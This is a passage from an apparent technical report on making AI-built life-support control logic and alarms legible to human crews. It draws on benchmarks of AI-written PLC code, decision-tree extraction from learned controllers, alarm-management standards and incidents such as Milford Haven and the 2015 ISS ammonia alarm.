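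With a deep decision tree, the crew could get an explanation of any single decision, since someone can always list the questions that led to it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls deep trees explainable for this reason, but not interpretable, because people cannot do the computation themselves. Knowing why the valve opened this morning helps the crew with that fault, but to change the program they need to know what it will do in situations that haven't happened yet.

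### Measuring legibility

The definition suggests three measures, each of which needs people to try something with the program.

An evaluator can measure prediction accuracy by giving people the program with sensor readings and stored values they have not seen before, and asking what each output will be after the next pass through the program. The scoring has to allow for guessing, because if the second fan is off 90% of the time, someone who always answers "off" will score 90% on randomly chosen readings. It is better to take many of the cases from near the limits and from branches that rarely run, since a crew will also meet these cases in an emergency.

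Evaluators can test fault-finding by inserting an error into the program and timing how long people take to find it. Some people will never find it, and leaving them out of the average makes the program look easier to understand than it is. The share of people who find the error before a deadline is more useful than the average time, with the deadline based on how long the plant would allow.

The last measure is whether people can change the program safely. An evaluator asks each participant to adapt it for five people, then runs tests the participant has not seen. The change succeeds only if the new behaviour works and every interlock still works. This measure needs a fair number of participants, because nine successes among ten participants would give a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate of about 55% to nearly 100%.

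All three scores depend on the people as well as the program, so comparing two versions of a program requires randomly assigning similar people to each. None of the evaluations of AI-written PLC code described below did this. They tested whether the programs worked, so they provide little direct evidence of whether a crew could take over the programs.

### Ladder diagrams, function charts and text

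The international standard IEC 61131-3 defines the usual PLC languages, and the same rule can be much easier to follow in one language than in another.

| Language | What the reader sees | Suits | Where readers can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ladder diagram | Rows of switches, each ending in an output that turns on when the switches complete a path | Interlocks | Long sequences, because the current step is stored in bits scattered over many rows |
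| Sequential function chart | Boxes for steps, joined by the conditions for moving on | Cycles, such as alternating between two carbon dioxide filters | Calculations, and rules that apply during every step |
| Structured Text | Lines of code | Arithmetic and feedback loops | The order of the lines |

In a ladder diagram, the oxygen rule would normally be a single row with two switches, "oxygen low" and "pressure not high", leading to the valve. Both switches must be closed for the valve to open, so the mistake in the two lines of text would be hard to make. The chart is better for the filters, because the crew can see at a glance which one is absorbing and what has to happen before the swap.

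Zhang and de Sousa (2025) write in *Converting IEC 61131-3 LD into SFC Using Large Language Model* that engineers prefer graphical languages because they correspond more closely to physical processes. They also think maintainers could understand many old ladder programs better as function charts. Both claims are plausible, but neither comes from a test with maintainers. Most research on AI-written PLC code has focused on Structured Text, which resembles most of the code in language models' training data. An AI-built cabin may therefore come with its control logic in Structured Text when its crew would prefer a graphical language.

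An AI could translate the ladder program into a chart. Zhang and de Sousa trained a small model, GPT-4o mini, to do this. It got 79% right on a mixed set of 100 programs and up to 91% on a set without alternative branches. With examples in the prompt instead of training, it got only 14% right on the mixed set. The charts were artificial and contained only steps, branches and transitions, with no actions, so the task was much simpler than translating a working plant's program. One common error was to leave out a branch that should run in parallel with others. In the cabin, a chart of the filter cycle could show the heater but omit the fan that cools it. Converting a chart back into a ladder diagram is easy, so a crew could do that and compare the behaviour of the two ladder programs before trusting the chart.

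### One fan rule, written twice

The choice of language can't help if the rule rests on a bad assumption about the equipment. Suppose a heater cleans the cabin's carbon dioxide filters, and a fan has to blow air through the filter first or it will overheat. One version of the rule starts the fan and waits five seconds:

```
FanOn := CleanRequest;
FanTimer(IN := FanOn, PT := T#5s);
HeaterOn := FanTimer.Q;
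```

The timer's output, `FanTimer.Q`, turns on once the fan command has been on for five seconds. The other version waits for a switch in the duct that detects moving air:

```
FanOn := CleanRequest AND NOT FanFault;
StartTimer(IN := FanOn AND NOT AirflowOK, PT := T#15s);
IF StartTimer.Q THEN FanFault := TRUE; END_IF;
HeaterOn := FanOn AND AirflowOK;
```

If no air moves for 15 seconds, this version records a fault and stops the fan until someone has checked it and reset the fault. With a healthy fan, which takes three seconds to reach full flow, both versions protect the filter. Now let a worn bearing stretch that to nine seconds:

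| Time since the request | Airflow | Heater, fixed wait | Heater, confirmed airflow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | None | Off | Off |
| 3 s | Too weak | Off | Off |
| 5 s | Too weak | On | Off |
| 9 s | Enough | On | On |

The fixed wait leaves the heater on for four seconds without enough air. If the fan never starts, the heater stays on until the cleaning request ends. The same happens if the fan fails halfway through cleaning, whereas the airflow version turns the heater off as soon as the switch opens.

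The fixed-wait version is shorter, and people would probably score better at predicting its outputs, but it is the worse program. Readers need to notice that it assumes the fan is moving air after five seconds and never checks. In the airflow version, if the switch sticks in the "air moving" position, the heater comes on at once, earlier than with the fixed wait. A careful engineer would therefore also require the switch to read "no air" before the fan starts.

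### AI-written programs in simulated plants

*PLCWorld*, published in October 2026, tests for this kind of error. Kim and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes on a workpiece, waits a fixed time and lifts. If the gripper closes too slowly, the lift rises without the workpiece. A test that checks only the order of the commands would pass this program, so the benchmark runs each program against a simulated plant. After every scan (one pass through the PLC program), the simulated equipment responds to the commands, and its new state determines the next sensor readings.

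The benchmark has 100 tasks, half about moving machinery and half about handling materials. Kim and colleagues invented the tasks but based them on 2,201 files from industrial projects, and four practitioners reviewed them. Easy tasks involve one basic function, medium tasks coordinate several functions of one job, and hard tasks involve independent jobs that share equipment. Each program runs under several conditions, such as a faster or slower gripper, which makes 473 cases in all. Six models each wrote three programs per task. They had one attempt at each program and could not run or correct it.

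GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96% of easy cases, 84.09% of medium cases and 24.51% of hard cases. The hard tasks also have far more inputs and outputs than the easy ones, so the drop does not show that shared equipment alone is the problem. Over all cases, the models compare like this:

| Model | Successful cases | Accepted cases that failed or breached a safety constraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.65% | 37.33% |
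| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.17% | 30.68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.42% | 33.17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.19% | 49.50% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 38.27% | 46.86% |
| GPT-4o | 2.18% | 87.67% |

"Accepted" means that the program passed a check of its format and its inputs and outputs. That is a low bar, since the check used neither an outside compiler nor formal verification. For GPT-5.5, 1,393 cases were accepted, and in 520 of them the program failed its task, breached a safety constraint, or both. It only failed the task in 289 cases and did both in 215. In the other 16, it completed the task but breached a safety constraint, which a test of task completion alone would have missed.

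Slowness explains few of the failures. When Kim and colleagues doubled the time allowed for completion, no model's success rate rose by more than 1.34 percentage points. They also adapted four published methods that let GPT-5.5 check and repair its work, but none was clearly better than asking the model once. The best, AutoPLC, succeeded in 63.0% of cases, compared with 61.1% for a matched set of single attempts, a difference well within the margin of error.

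The only model from September 2026 in the test was Gemini 3.8 Flash. That month's flagship models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, were not tested and may well do better, so the percentages are a poor guide to what an owner could get from the best model today. The simulated plants are factory machines, and nobody has compared the simulations with measurements from real equipment. The cabin's slow air loops are a different kind of control problem, but its filter cycle is fairly similar because its valves, fan and heater have to act in order.

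### When the program and its checks share a mistake

Agents4PLC, one of the methods in the test, has an AI write both a program and the properties that a model checker then tries to prove. In one task, a gripper holds a workpiece above a receiver and has to release it. Input X22 turns on once the receiver has the workpiece. The AI treated X22 as a signal that the receiver was ready, so its program doesn't open the gripper until X22 is on. But X22 can't turn on until the gripper opens, so the workpiece stays in the gripper for all 1,600 scans of the test.

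This program passed model checking. The AI had based the properties on the same reading of X22 as the program, so they also required X22 to be on before the gripper opened. The checker also had no model of the plant and let every input change freely, so it could not detect that X22 would never turn on by itself.

Model checking did fairly well when it finished. The checker proved the properties of 11 of the 100 programs, and these succeeded in 37 of 40 cases with no safety breaches. All three failures came from the gripper program. But the checker reached its two-minute limit on 69 programs, and the ones it could finish were probably simpler and so more likely to work anyway. Another method, LLM4PLC, applied its model checker to the AI's plan, so even a successful proof would not have guaranteed anything about the final program.

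Legible code would have helped here. The condition for opening the gripper is short, and a technician who knows what X22 means would see the problem quickly. A cabin program could make the same mistake by waiting for airflow before starting the fan. To catch it, someone has to compare the condition with a correct description of the sensor, preferably from a source other than the AI that wrote the program.

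### Errors that last a few scans

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written programs with hidden reference programs after every scan. The benchmark has 301 tasks, mostly small reusable blocks of control logic. Eight models using four methods produced 9,632 results, of which 83.99% compiled and 72.07% matched the reference throughout. About one in eight results therefore compiled but behaved incorrectly.

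Some of the errors vanish quickly. One program was supposed to pass values along a row of four stored bits, from the first to the last. It updated the first bit, then copied the new value into the second, and so on, filling the whole row with one value at once. A reset two scans later hid the mistake. Chen and colleagues found that checking only the last scan missed 98 of 157 programs that ran but behaved wrongly, while checking the first, the last and every fifth scan missed 34.

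A wrong value that lasts a tenth of a second won't affect the cabin's carbon dioxide level, but it could matter if it trips an interlock that stays tripped or advances the filter cycle by a step. A crew reading the trend display the next morning would see a valve in the wrong position but nothing to explain it.

The most common of the 157 errors were mistakes in updating outputs (27%), in arithmetic and limits (22%), and in timing or the order of calls (16%). These would make realistic planted faults for a legibility test. When the models wrote programs directly, they got 87% right if the reference program had 20 lines or fewer, and 49% if it had more than 80. Long programs presumably also do harder jobs, but splitting control logic into short blocks seems sensible for both the AI that writes them and the people who read them.

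Chen and colleagues raised the success rate from 74.6% to 83.3% by having the model write five candidate programs, repair those that did not compile, and choose one using tests it had written beforehand. This required processing about nine times as much text. The tests were unreliable. In a small trial on 24 tasks, the researchers could run 138 sets of tests repeatedly on the correct reference program, which passed only 75 of them. A crew that inherits an AI's tests along with its program should expect some of the tests to be wrong.

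Some tests that people maintain are also faulty. For *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a public set of 117 PLC tasks audited by engineers, who found faulty pass criteria in 43. SemaPLC is a coding agent that treats all of a program's earlier test results as invalid after any edit, however small. A crew could adopt the same rule. Tu and colleagues report that the agent beat the alternatives they tried with all seven models. But the version that Kim and colleagues adapted for *PLCWorld* did no better than a single attempt, so the agent's advantage may depend on the tasks and the set-up.

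### Diagrams assembled from tested blocks

An AI can build control programs the way control engineers usually do, by connecting ready-made blocks, such as a PID controller or a valve driver, in a function block diagram, instead of writing every line. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-5 do this from written descriptions of ten plants, including a desalination intake and a steel works. The descriptions were synthetic, modelled on real ones, and had 65 sections. Using ready-made blocks limits the ways the AI can go wrong. It also suits people taking over, because they can learn a dozen or so blocks once and then recognise them everywhere.

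GPT-5 chose the right control strategy in every section and made 98.6% of the strategy's connections correctly. It set 168 of 173 alarm values correctly and invented or left out the other five. These figures come from comparing diagrams with expert-reviewed versions, without simulating a plant. They exclude the "glue logic", the small AND, OR and NOT gates between the blocks, because there are many valid ways to draw it. That is a serious gap for a handover, because much of the interlocking is in the glue logic.

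Koziolek and colleagues say the tool saves 94–96% of the labour, but this excludes checking that the diagram does what the description asks. They estimate that checking takes a median of 42.8 minutes per section, manual drawing takes two to three times as long (86 to 128 minutes), and correcting the AI's diagram takes 5 minutes. If both sides include the checking, the work falls from 128–171 minutes to about 48, a saving of 63–72%. That is still large, but most of the remaining time goes into understanding the diagram.

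The estimated checking times come closest to measuring legibility in these evaluations. They range from 19 minutes to almost two hours per section, and the largest diagram had 68 connections. The estimates rely on assumptions such as one minute per connection, and nobody timed engineers at work or checked what they missed.

### Turning a learned controller into a decision tree

When the AI is a neural network that runs the plant directly, there is no control program to read. One way to get one is to fit a decision tree to the network's behaviour. The best-known method is VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends it to several cooperating controllers, describes how it works:

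1. Begin with the trained network and its estimates of how well each action will turn out in each state.
2. Let the current tree run the simulated plant and record the states it gets into. In the opening round there is no tree yet, so the network does this itself.
3. Label each state with the action the network would have taken, and add it to a growing collection.
4. Draw a training set from the collection, choosing states more often if a mistake there would be costly.
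5. Fit a new tree, go back to step 2, and at the end keep the tree that performed best.

Step 2 is there because a tree that copies the network imperfectly will drift into states the network would have avoided, and it needs to learn what to do there. The weight of a state in step 4 is

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the expected future reward after action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected reward if the network carries on as usual. Suppose that at 1024 mbar V is −1, but opening the oxygen valve would lead to −50. The weight is 49. At 1005 mbar the worst action leads to −2, so the weight is 1. The tree sees the dangerous state 49 times as often and spends more of its limited questions on it. This works only for dangers that the reward includes. If the designers never penalised overheating a filter, the tree has no particular reason to learn about it, and the interlock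 for it has to come from an engineer.

VIPER also needs a fixed list of actions, so a valve that can open by any amount has to move in steps, such as 10% at a time. Its trees can grow too large to read. A tree with three levels has at most eight endings, but one with only 12 levels can have 4,096, as in the earlier example.

### Searching for readable code directly

The alternative is never to have an unreadable controller. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve* a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. Google used it to find a rule for placing computing jobs on machines in its data centres. The rule scores each machine like this:

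score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. If a job needs half of each, the score is −3. If it needs 90% of the processor capacity and 10% of the memory, the score is about −10.1. The rule therefore avoids machines on which the job would use up one resource and leave the other idle.

Google reports that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of its computing resources worldwide. Google chose it over a deep reinforcement learning approach because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. An engineer can check any of the rule's decisions with a calculator. But the formula came from a search, so it has no design rationale to explain why the two ratios count equally, and an engineer who wanted to change their weighting would have to run the tests again.

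Job placement is an easy problem for this approach because a simulator can replay old workloads and a poor choice only wastes capacity. A cabin would need a simulator that models slow fans and drifting sensors. Otherwise, the search could easily settle on a short, neat rule with a five-second wait.

### What legibility costs

A readable controller can perform as well as an unreadable one, though people often assume it must perform worse. The scheduling rule is one example, and VIPER's trees are others. Bastani and colleagues report that their trees performed as well as the original networks at balancing a pole on a cart and playing versions of the video game Pong, but these are small problems.

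In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, An, Ding and Du (2024) extracted decision trees from a learned controller for heating and cooling buildings. In simulation, the trees saved 68.4% more energy than the leading learned method and kept the occupants more comfortable. A perfect copy of the learned controller would perform no better than the original, but that controller picks its actions partly by random search, and the trees may have done better because they remove this randomness. The result is therefore little evidence that trees would improve a controller that already acts consistently.

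Converting a trained network into a tree can hurt performance when the tree has to be very small. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees can perform worse than the best possible trees of the same size. VIPER trains the tree to imitate a strategy that may be too complicated for a small tree to reproduce, so it can miss a simpler strategy that would have worked better. Trees optimised directly for performance often came close to the best achievable result with only three levels. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) seems to contradict this, since it reports that trees converted from a trained network can outperform trees trained directly. The two findings are probably compatible, because finding the best possible tree takes a great deal of computation and suits small problems, while ordinary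 direct training struggles even to balance a pole on a cart.

Making control logic readable doesn't always worsen performance, but nobody can promise that it won't in a given plant. The old fixed rules in Google's cooling system used more energy than the AI, but they predate it, so they don't show how well readable rules extracted from the AI would have performed. For the cabin, the owner can measure any loss by running a tree and the network on the same simulated month and comparing power use, time outside the target ranges and interlock trips. If the tree uses 3% more power, most crews would probably accept it. If it lets carbon dioxide reach 1.5% whenever everyone exercises, it needs another level or a rule written by hand.

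People can add such rules without retraining anything. *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) extracts trees from a learned job scheduler and patches them for unusual cases that they handle badly. A patched tree is no longer a copy of the network, and each patch makes it a little longer, so the crew should repeat the prediction test after a few patches.

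All of this has to happen before the AI is withdrawn. VIPER repeatedly queries the network for the action it would take in states that only the tree reaches, and the plant's archive does not contain those actions. Once the network is gone, the crew can fit a tree only to the network's recorded actions, and that tree will have the same blind spots as a program reconstructed from old records.

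## Warnings that lead to the right action

Readable control logic helps a crew only if they look at it in time. They usually look because of an alarm, which is a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. A good alarm leads someone who was asleep a minute ago to the right action. Whether it does depends mostly on decisions people made long before it sounded.

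### Alarms, messages, predictions and trips

The cabin's screen can show four kinds of signal, which call for different behaviour:

| Signal | Example | What the crew have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status message | Filter B is absorbing | Nothing |
| Prediction | Filter B will need replacing in about nine days | Plan the work |
| Alarm | Carbon dioxide has been above 0.6% for ten minutes | Find the cause and correct it within hours |
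| Automatic trip | An interlock has shut the oxygen valve at 1025 mbar | Check that the valve really shut, and find out why the pressure rose before resetting it |

Britain's Health and Safety Executive advises in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and that operators should have enough time to carry it out. "Filter B is absorbing" fails this test, so it belongs on a status page. A prediction passes once the harm is so close that somebody has to act now. In the cabin leak described earlier, for example, the pressure is still harmless at 1000 mbar but will reach the working limit in ten minutes.

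After a trip, the automation has already acted and the immediate hazard may be over, but its action has side effects. With the oxygen valve shut, four people lower the oxygen level by roughly a tenth of a point an hour. If nobody resets the valve, a low-oxygen alarm could follow within a couple of hours.

The International Space Station sorts its alarms into emergencies, warnings and cautions. *Reaction to Anomalies in space* (Campa and Albini, 2017) relates this order to the station's priorities of crew first, then vehicle, then mission. A low-ranked alarm can still need a prompt response. *VASCO Verification Models for Advanced Human-Automation Interaction*, a set of slides by Lüdtke, Wortelen and colleagues (2014), lists the alarms of Columbus, the station's European laboratory. High carbon dioxide is a warning and a clogged air grid is only a caution, yet the crew must respond to the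 clogged grid within one orbit, or about an hour and a half. An alarm should therefore show its deadline as well as its rank.

### Signals designed for an AI

Designers who expect an AI to supervise a plant have little reason to limit the number of signals. Moddemann, Steude and colleagues report in *Automated Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis of the Environmental Control System* that Columbus sends about 20,000 signals to the ground. Its life-support system alone produces more than a thousand readings a second. A learned model can use all of them. If the AI is no longer available and every reading that crosses a limit triggers an alarm, the crew will get far more alarms than they can read.

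The AI may also describe the plant's condition in codes that mean nothing to a person. Even systems built by people can have this problem. In Lüdtke and colleagues' model of the task, an operator works out the state of the air loop in Columbus by looking up the modes of four fans and comparing them with a list. The loop is in "Nominal1" if the first cabin fan is running at speed 9,200, the second is off, and the fans that exchange air with the next module are at 8,784 and 9,960. Software makes this comparison instantly, so the screen might as well display the loop's state.

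Data standards solve only part of this problem. iTeh's *April 2026 Update* (2026) describes a new edition of IEC 62541-9, which specifies how industrial software represents alarms so that other software can monitor and manage them. An alarm can follow such a standard and still read "Mode 7 deviation, 0.62", so someone also has to write an instruction that tells the crew what to do.

An AI can also compensate for a fault so well that nobody notices it. Suppose a carbon dioxide filter slowly clogs, and the AI keeps the cabin's carbon dioxide level at 0.4% by speeding up the fan. The fan starts at 50% of full speed and needs another five percentage points every week. After ten weeks it reaches 100%, the carbon dioxide level starts to rise, and the crew get an alarm for what looks like a sudden fault.

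A message when the fan speed passed 80% would have given the crew four weeks' notice. It would count as a prediction, since it wouldn't need an immediate response. An AI that compensates for faults should report how much capacity it has left as well as whether the air is good. This matters even more if the owner withdraws the AI in week eight, because the crew could easily mistake a fan speed of 90% for normal.

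### What engineers decide about each alarm

Process plants have had a similar problem, because computers made alarms almost free to add. Three documents now guide the design of alarm systems. One is the American standard, the International Society of Automation (ISA)'s *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), known as ISA-18.2. Another is its international counterpart, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), or IEC 62682. According to ISA, the first IEC version, published in 2014, developed from the 2009 American standard, and ISA then used it as the starting point for its 2016 edition.

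The third is a guide from a British industry association, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), usually called EEMUA 191 and now in its fourth edition. Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that this edition adds material on remote sites, which could be useful for habitats that run empty. The 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 may be out of date. One catalogue lists it as the latest, but the American National Standards Institute's shop marks it "Historical", so a buyer should ask ISA before relying on it.

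The central task is rationalisation, in which a team reviews every proposed alarm, decides whether to keep it and records why. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide based on ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, notes that people in existing plants often can't tell why an alarm exists. The crew of an AI-built cabin could have the same problem from the first day unless the owner requires the AI's designers to do this review.

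If the carbon dioxide remover's fan stops, the cabin might display the warnings "fan stopped", "airflow low", "filter cleaning late" and, hours later, "carbon dioxide high". It makes sense to keep the first and last as alarms, because the first names the cause, which is where the team starts, and the last also catches faults unrelated to the fan. The other two can go on the status page. The IChemE Safety Centre says a common pitfall is to show causes and effects at similar priority.

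The team then writes down what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how long they have to do it. If there is nothing for the operator to do, the signal isn't an alarm. The consequence and the time available determine the alarm's priority.

Engineers also have to stop the alarm from chattering, or switching on and off repeatedly. Suppose the carbon dioxide level is 0.6% and the sensor's reading wobbles by 0.02 points. An alarm set at exactly 0.6% could sound dozens of times an hour. A delay and a deadband prevent this. With the delay, the alarm sounds only after the reading has stayed high for ten minutes, and with the deadband, it clears only when the reading falls below 0.55%. The delay does little harm here because the level rises by only about 0.015 points in ten minutes. The same delay on the pressure alarm would be disastrous because the crew have only nine minutes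 to deal with the leak.

Operators who need to silence an alarm can shelve it, which hides it for a limited time before it returns automatically. Designers can also have the system suppress an alarm when it has no meaning, such as a low-airflow alarm on a filter that is switched off. Hidden alarms are particularly dangerous at a handover because a system with a hidden alarm looks the same as a healthy one. The people taking over should get a list of all hidden alarms, with the reason for each and the date it returns.

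Alarms need review for as long as the plant runs. One inexpensive method in the IChemE Safety Centre's guide is to count how many of the past month's or year's alarms would have sounded under the proposed settings. A cabin's owner could do this with the AI's records before withdrawing the AI.

### A response sheet for rising carbon dioxide

The crew need the result of this work on a single page. The sheet below uses the imaginary equipment and the times from the manual entry given earlier:

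| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Alarm | Cabin carbon dioxide high |
| Applies to | Program version 14, four people, 100 m³ cabin |
| Trigger | The wall sensor reads above 0.6% for ten minutes. The alarm clears below 0.55% |
| Priority | Medium. High above 1.5% |
| Likely causes | Full filter, stopped fan, blocked intake grid, valve in the wrong position, faulty sensor, several people exercising |
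| If nobody acts | About 1.5% after ten hours, and the 2% limit after about 15 |
| What the controller has done | Set the remover's fan to full speed. It will take no further action |
| Check first | Hold the handheld meter beside the wall sensor. If it reads more than 0.1 points lower, turn to the sheet for sensor faults. Take another reading where people are sleeping |
| Action | Feel for air at the remover's outlet. If there is none, check the fan's power and clear the intake grid. If air is moving, confirm that filter B is clean, close valve V1 and open valve V2. If filter B is not clean, start the fallback |
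| Expected response | The level stops rising within 20 minutes, then falls by about 0.09 points an hour |
| Deadline | If the level has not fallen by 0.05 points after 90 minutes, start the fallback. Have it running within ten hours of the alarm |
| Fallback | Put 2 kg of lithium hydroxide in the emergency canister every eight hours and run its fan |
| Go to the fallback at once if | The level passes 1.5%, or anyone has a headache or is unusually short of breath |
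| Look for fire if | The level rises by more than 0.2 points an hour and nobody is exercising |
| Suppression | Shelve for up to one hour while someone is working on the fault. Do not shelve it while everyone is asleep |
| Review | After every alarm, and after any change to the program, the filters or the number of people |

The priority is medium because the crew have about 15 hours. In a 20 m³ capsule, the same alarm would give them about three hours, so it would need a higher priority and different deadlines. If an AI copied the sheet from one vehicle to the other, the sheet would look correct but be dangerous.

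The 90-minute deadline stops people from spending all night on a repair that is almost working. They can continue the repair once the lithium hydroxide is absorbing carbon dioxide.

In weightlessness, warm air doesn't rise, so fans have to carry carbon dioxide and smoke to the sensors. Moddemann and colleagues point out that poor ventilation can therefore keep both from being noticed. If the cabin's circulation fans stop, the wall sensor may read an acceptable 0.4% while carbon dioxide collects around somebody's face. The cabin needs a separate alarm for circulation, with its own sheet.

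### Alarm floods and the refinery at Milford Haven

A good sheet is no help if it is one of thirty that the crew should be reading at the same time. An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. The IChemE Safety Centre gives these targets, which apply to each operator where they concern alarm rates:

| Measure | ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 | EEMUA 191 |
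| --- | --- | --- |
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | About 1 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | 20 |
| Alarms that stay on for a long time, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 | Fewer than 10 |
| Time spent in alarm floods | Less than 1% | Not given |
| Low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% | About 80%, 15% and 5% |

The guide defines an alarm flood as starting when more than ten alarms occur in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five. It predates the current editions of IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191, so an owner should check its figures before putting them in a contract.

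The average of one is based on the expectation that an operator needs ten minutes to assess an alarm, act and see the plant respond. At that rate, ten alarms take an hour and forty minutes to handle, so an operator can fall far behind before a flood has officially begun.

These limits suit large plants with staffed control rooms, and the guide tells smaller ones to adjust them. One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, which would be intolerable for four people who also have to sleep and do other work. A cabin also can't meet the guide's target that the ten most frequent alarms make up less than 1% of the total (up to 5% is rated sub-optimal). If it has only 60 different alarms, the ten most frequent must account for at least about 17%, however well they are designed.

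The 24 July 1994 accident at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, is the standard example of the danger of alarm floods. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also describes a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it open, displays that gave no overview of the process, poor maintenance, and a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed. People tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

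Fewer alarms would have given operators more time to think and a better chance of noticing that the readings contradicted each other, though this alone would not have opened the valve. Operators also have no reason to check a valve that appears to be open, even while its effects set off alarms elsewhere. In the cabin, the screen might show valve V2 open while no air flows through filter B. A simple rule could compare the two readings and trigger the message "V2 shows open but there is no flow", which would be more useful than several alarms about the consequences.

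The refinery also shows why someone should decide in advance when to stop, because during a flood of alarms each one can seem to need just one more adjustment. The cabin's crew have a deadline on their sheet for the lithium hydroxide, and they should have similar rules for shutting down other equipment.

### How often an alarm is right

A quiet alarm system can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose a fault is present in one hour out of every 1,000. The alarm detects it 99% of the time, and in each hour without a fault there is a 1% chance of a false alarm. The share of alarms that are real is

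share = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the chance of a fault in a given hour, d the chance of detecting it, and f the chance of a false alarm. In 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, there are 100 hours with a fault and 99,900 without. The alarm sounds in 99 of the first and 999 of the second, so only 99 alarms out of 1,098 are real:

| Chance of a false alarm in an hour | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
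| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99 | About 100 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99 | About 10 | 91% |

Better detection barely changes this. An alarm that caught every fault but still had a 1% false-alarm rate would also be right 9% of the times it sounded, because faults are so rare that false alarms far outnumber real ones.

The limits on alarm rates don't reveal this problem. If the cabin has 50 such alarms, the crew get a false one about every two hours. That is far below the limit of one every ten minutes, so the system would pass even though more than nine in ten of its alarms were false.

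Requiring two sensors to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given hour and they fail independently, both will be wrong in the same hour only 0.01% of the time. Both will detect a real fault about 98% of the time, so the share of alarms that are real rises from 9% to 91%. However, the system will miss about one more real fault in every hundred, and the improvement can disappear if the sensors share a power supply or a computer.

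Responding to an alarm that is right 9% of the time is worthwhile on average if ignoring a real fault is more than about ten times as bad as responding to a false alarm. Looking at a carbon dioxide meter takes a minute, so the crew should always do it, but shutting down the whole cabin for every alarm would be hard to justify. UKOPA (2025), a body for British pipeline operators, writes that organisations with exceptional safety records respond strongly to weak signals and accept many more false alarms than process plants usually do.

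But people don't follow the formula. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that operators who get too many alarms stop believing them and get into the habit of ignoring them. This is industry guidance, not an experimental result, and it doesn't say how many false alarms are too many. Many false alarms may make operators slow to act when an alarm sounds, which is dangerous. Misses would presumably have a different effect. After an alarm has missed a fault, operators may keep checking the gauges when it is silent, which mostly takes time away from other work. The next section covers experiments in simulated life support that look at how people act on automated advice that can be wrong.

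### The space station's false ammonia alarm

On 14 January 2015, an alarm warned of a possible ammonia leak into the American side of the International Space Station. The station uses ammonia, which is toxic to breathe, to carry away heat. No sensor had detected ammonia in the air. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chemical leak scare prompts astronauts to abandon part of space station* reports that the alarm came from a rise in pressure in the water loop of one of the two cooling systems. The rise could have meant that ammonia was getting into the loop.

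*Alarm sends astronauts to shelter at space station* (2015) reports that the six crew members twice put on masks and went to the Russian side of the station. Meanwhile, the station's protection software shut down one of its two cooling loops. Boucher (2015), in *NASA ISS On-Orbit Status 14 January 2015*, lists equipment that turned off in two connecting modules and in the Japanese and European laboratories. The crew therefore had to deal with both an alarm and an automatic shutdown, which seem to have had the same cause.

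There was no ammonia leak. NASA (2015) suspected a transient error message in a relay computer that passes data between the station's systems, and turning the computer off and on cleared the error. Before anyone went back, flight controllers compared data from several other systems and found no sign of ammonia. Two crew members in masks then took air samples, according to collectSPACE. The hatch reopened about 11 hours after the alarm according to *ISS Astronauts Leave Russian Segment After Ammonia Warning Proven False* (The Moscow Times, 2015), or about ten hours after it based on Boucher's time for the alarm.

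The alarm was false, but the crew was right to leave. Losing a few hours of work does little harm compared with breathing ammonia, so leaving is right even if only one such alarm in a hundred is real. The crew also didn't need to know the cause to respond, so they got to safe air first and people worked it out afterwards.

The checks were useful because they didn't rely on the suspect message. If the crew had only rechecked the pressure reading, the same relay computer might have shown the same wrong value. Air samples are conclusive because they measure what could harm people. For the same reason, the carbon dioxide sheet starts with a handheld meter.

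Another crew might lack the station's separate segment to shelter in and the large team on the ground that studied the data all day. A crew at Mars would have to make most of the checks themselves, so they would need sampling equipment inside their refuge and a written rule for deciding when to go back.

### Why the same step can trigger a different alarm

Whether the clogged-grid caution in Columbus appears can depend on how somebody left the system earlier. The grid covers the intake through which cabin air returns to the fans. Lüdtke and colleagues studied a report that the caution had appeared while people were preparing to clean a smoke detector. They modeled the fans, the alarms and the written procedure, and used a model checker to run the procedure from different starting points.

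The caution appeared when the model started with the fans as they had been in the reported case, but not when the return fan started in a degraded state. The team also ran two copies of the model through the same steps at the same time, and the caution appeared in only one. Someone who had carried out the procedure before without trouble could reasonably conclude that a new fault had appeared, when only the starting configuration was different.

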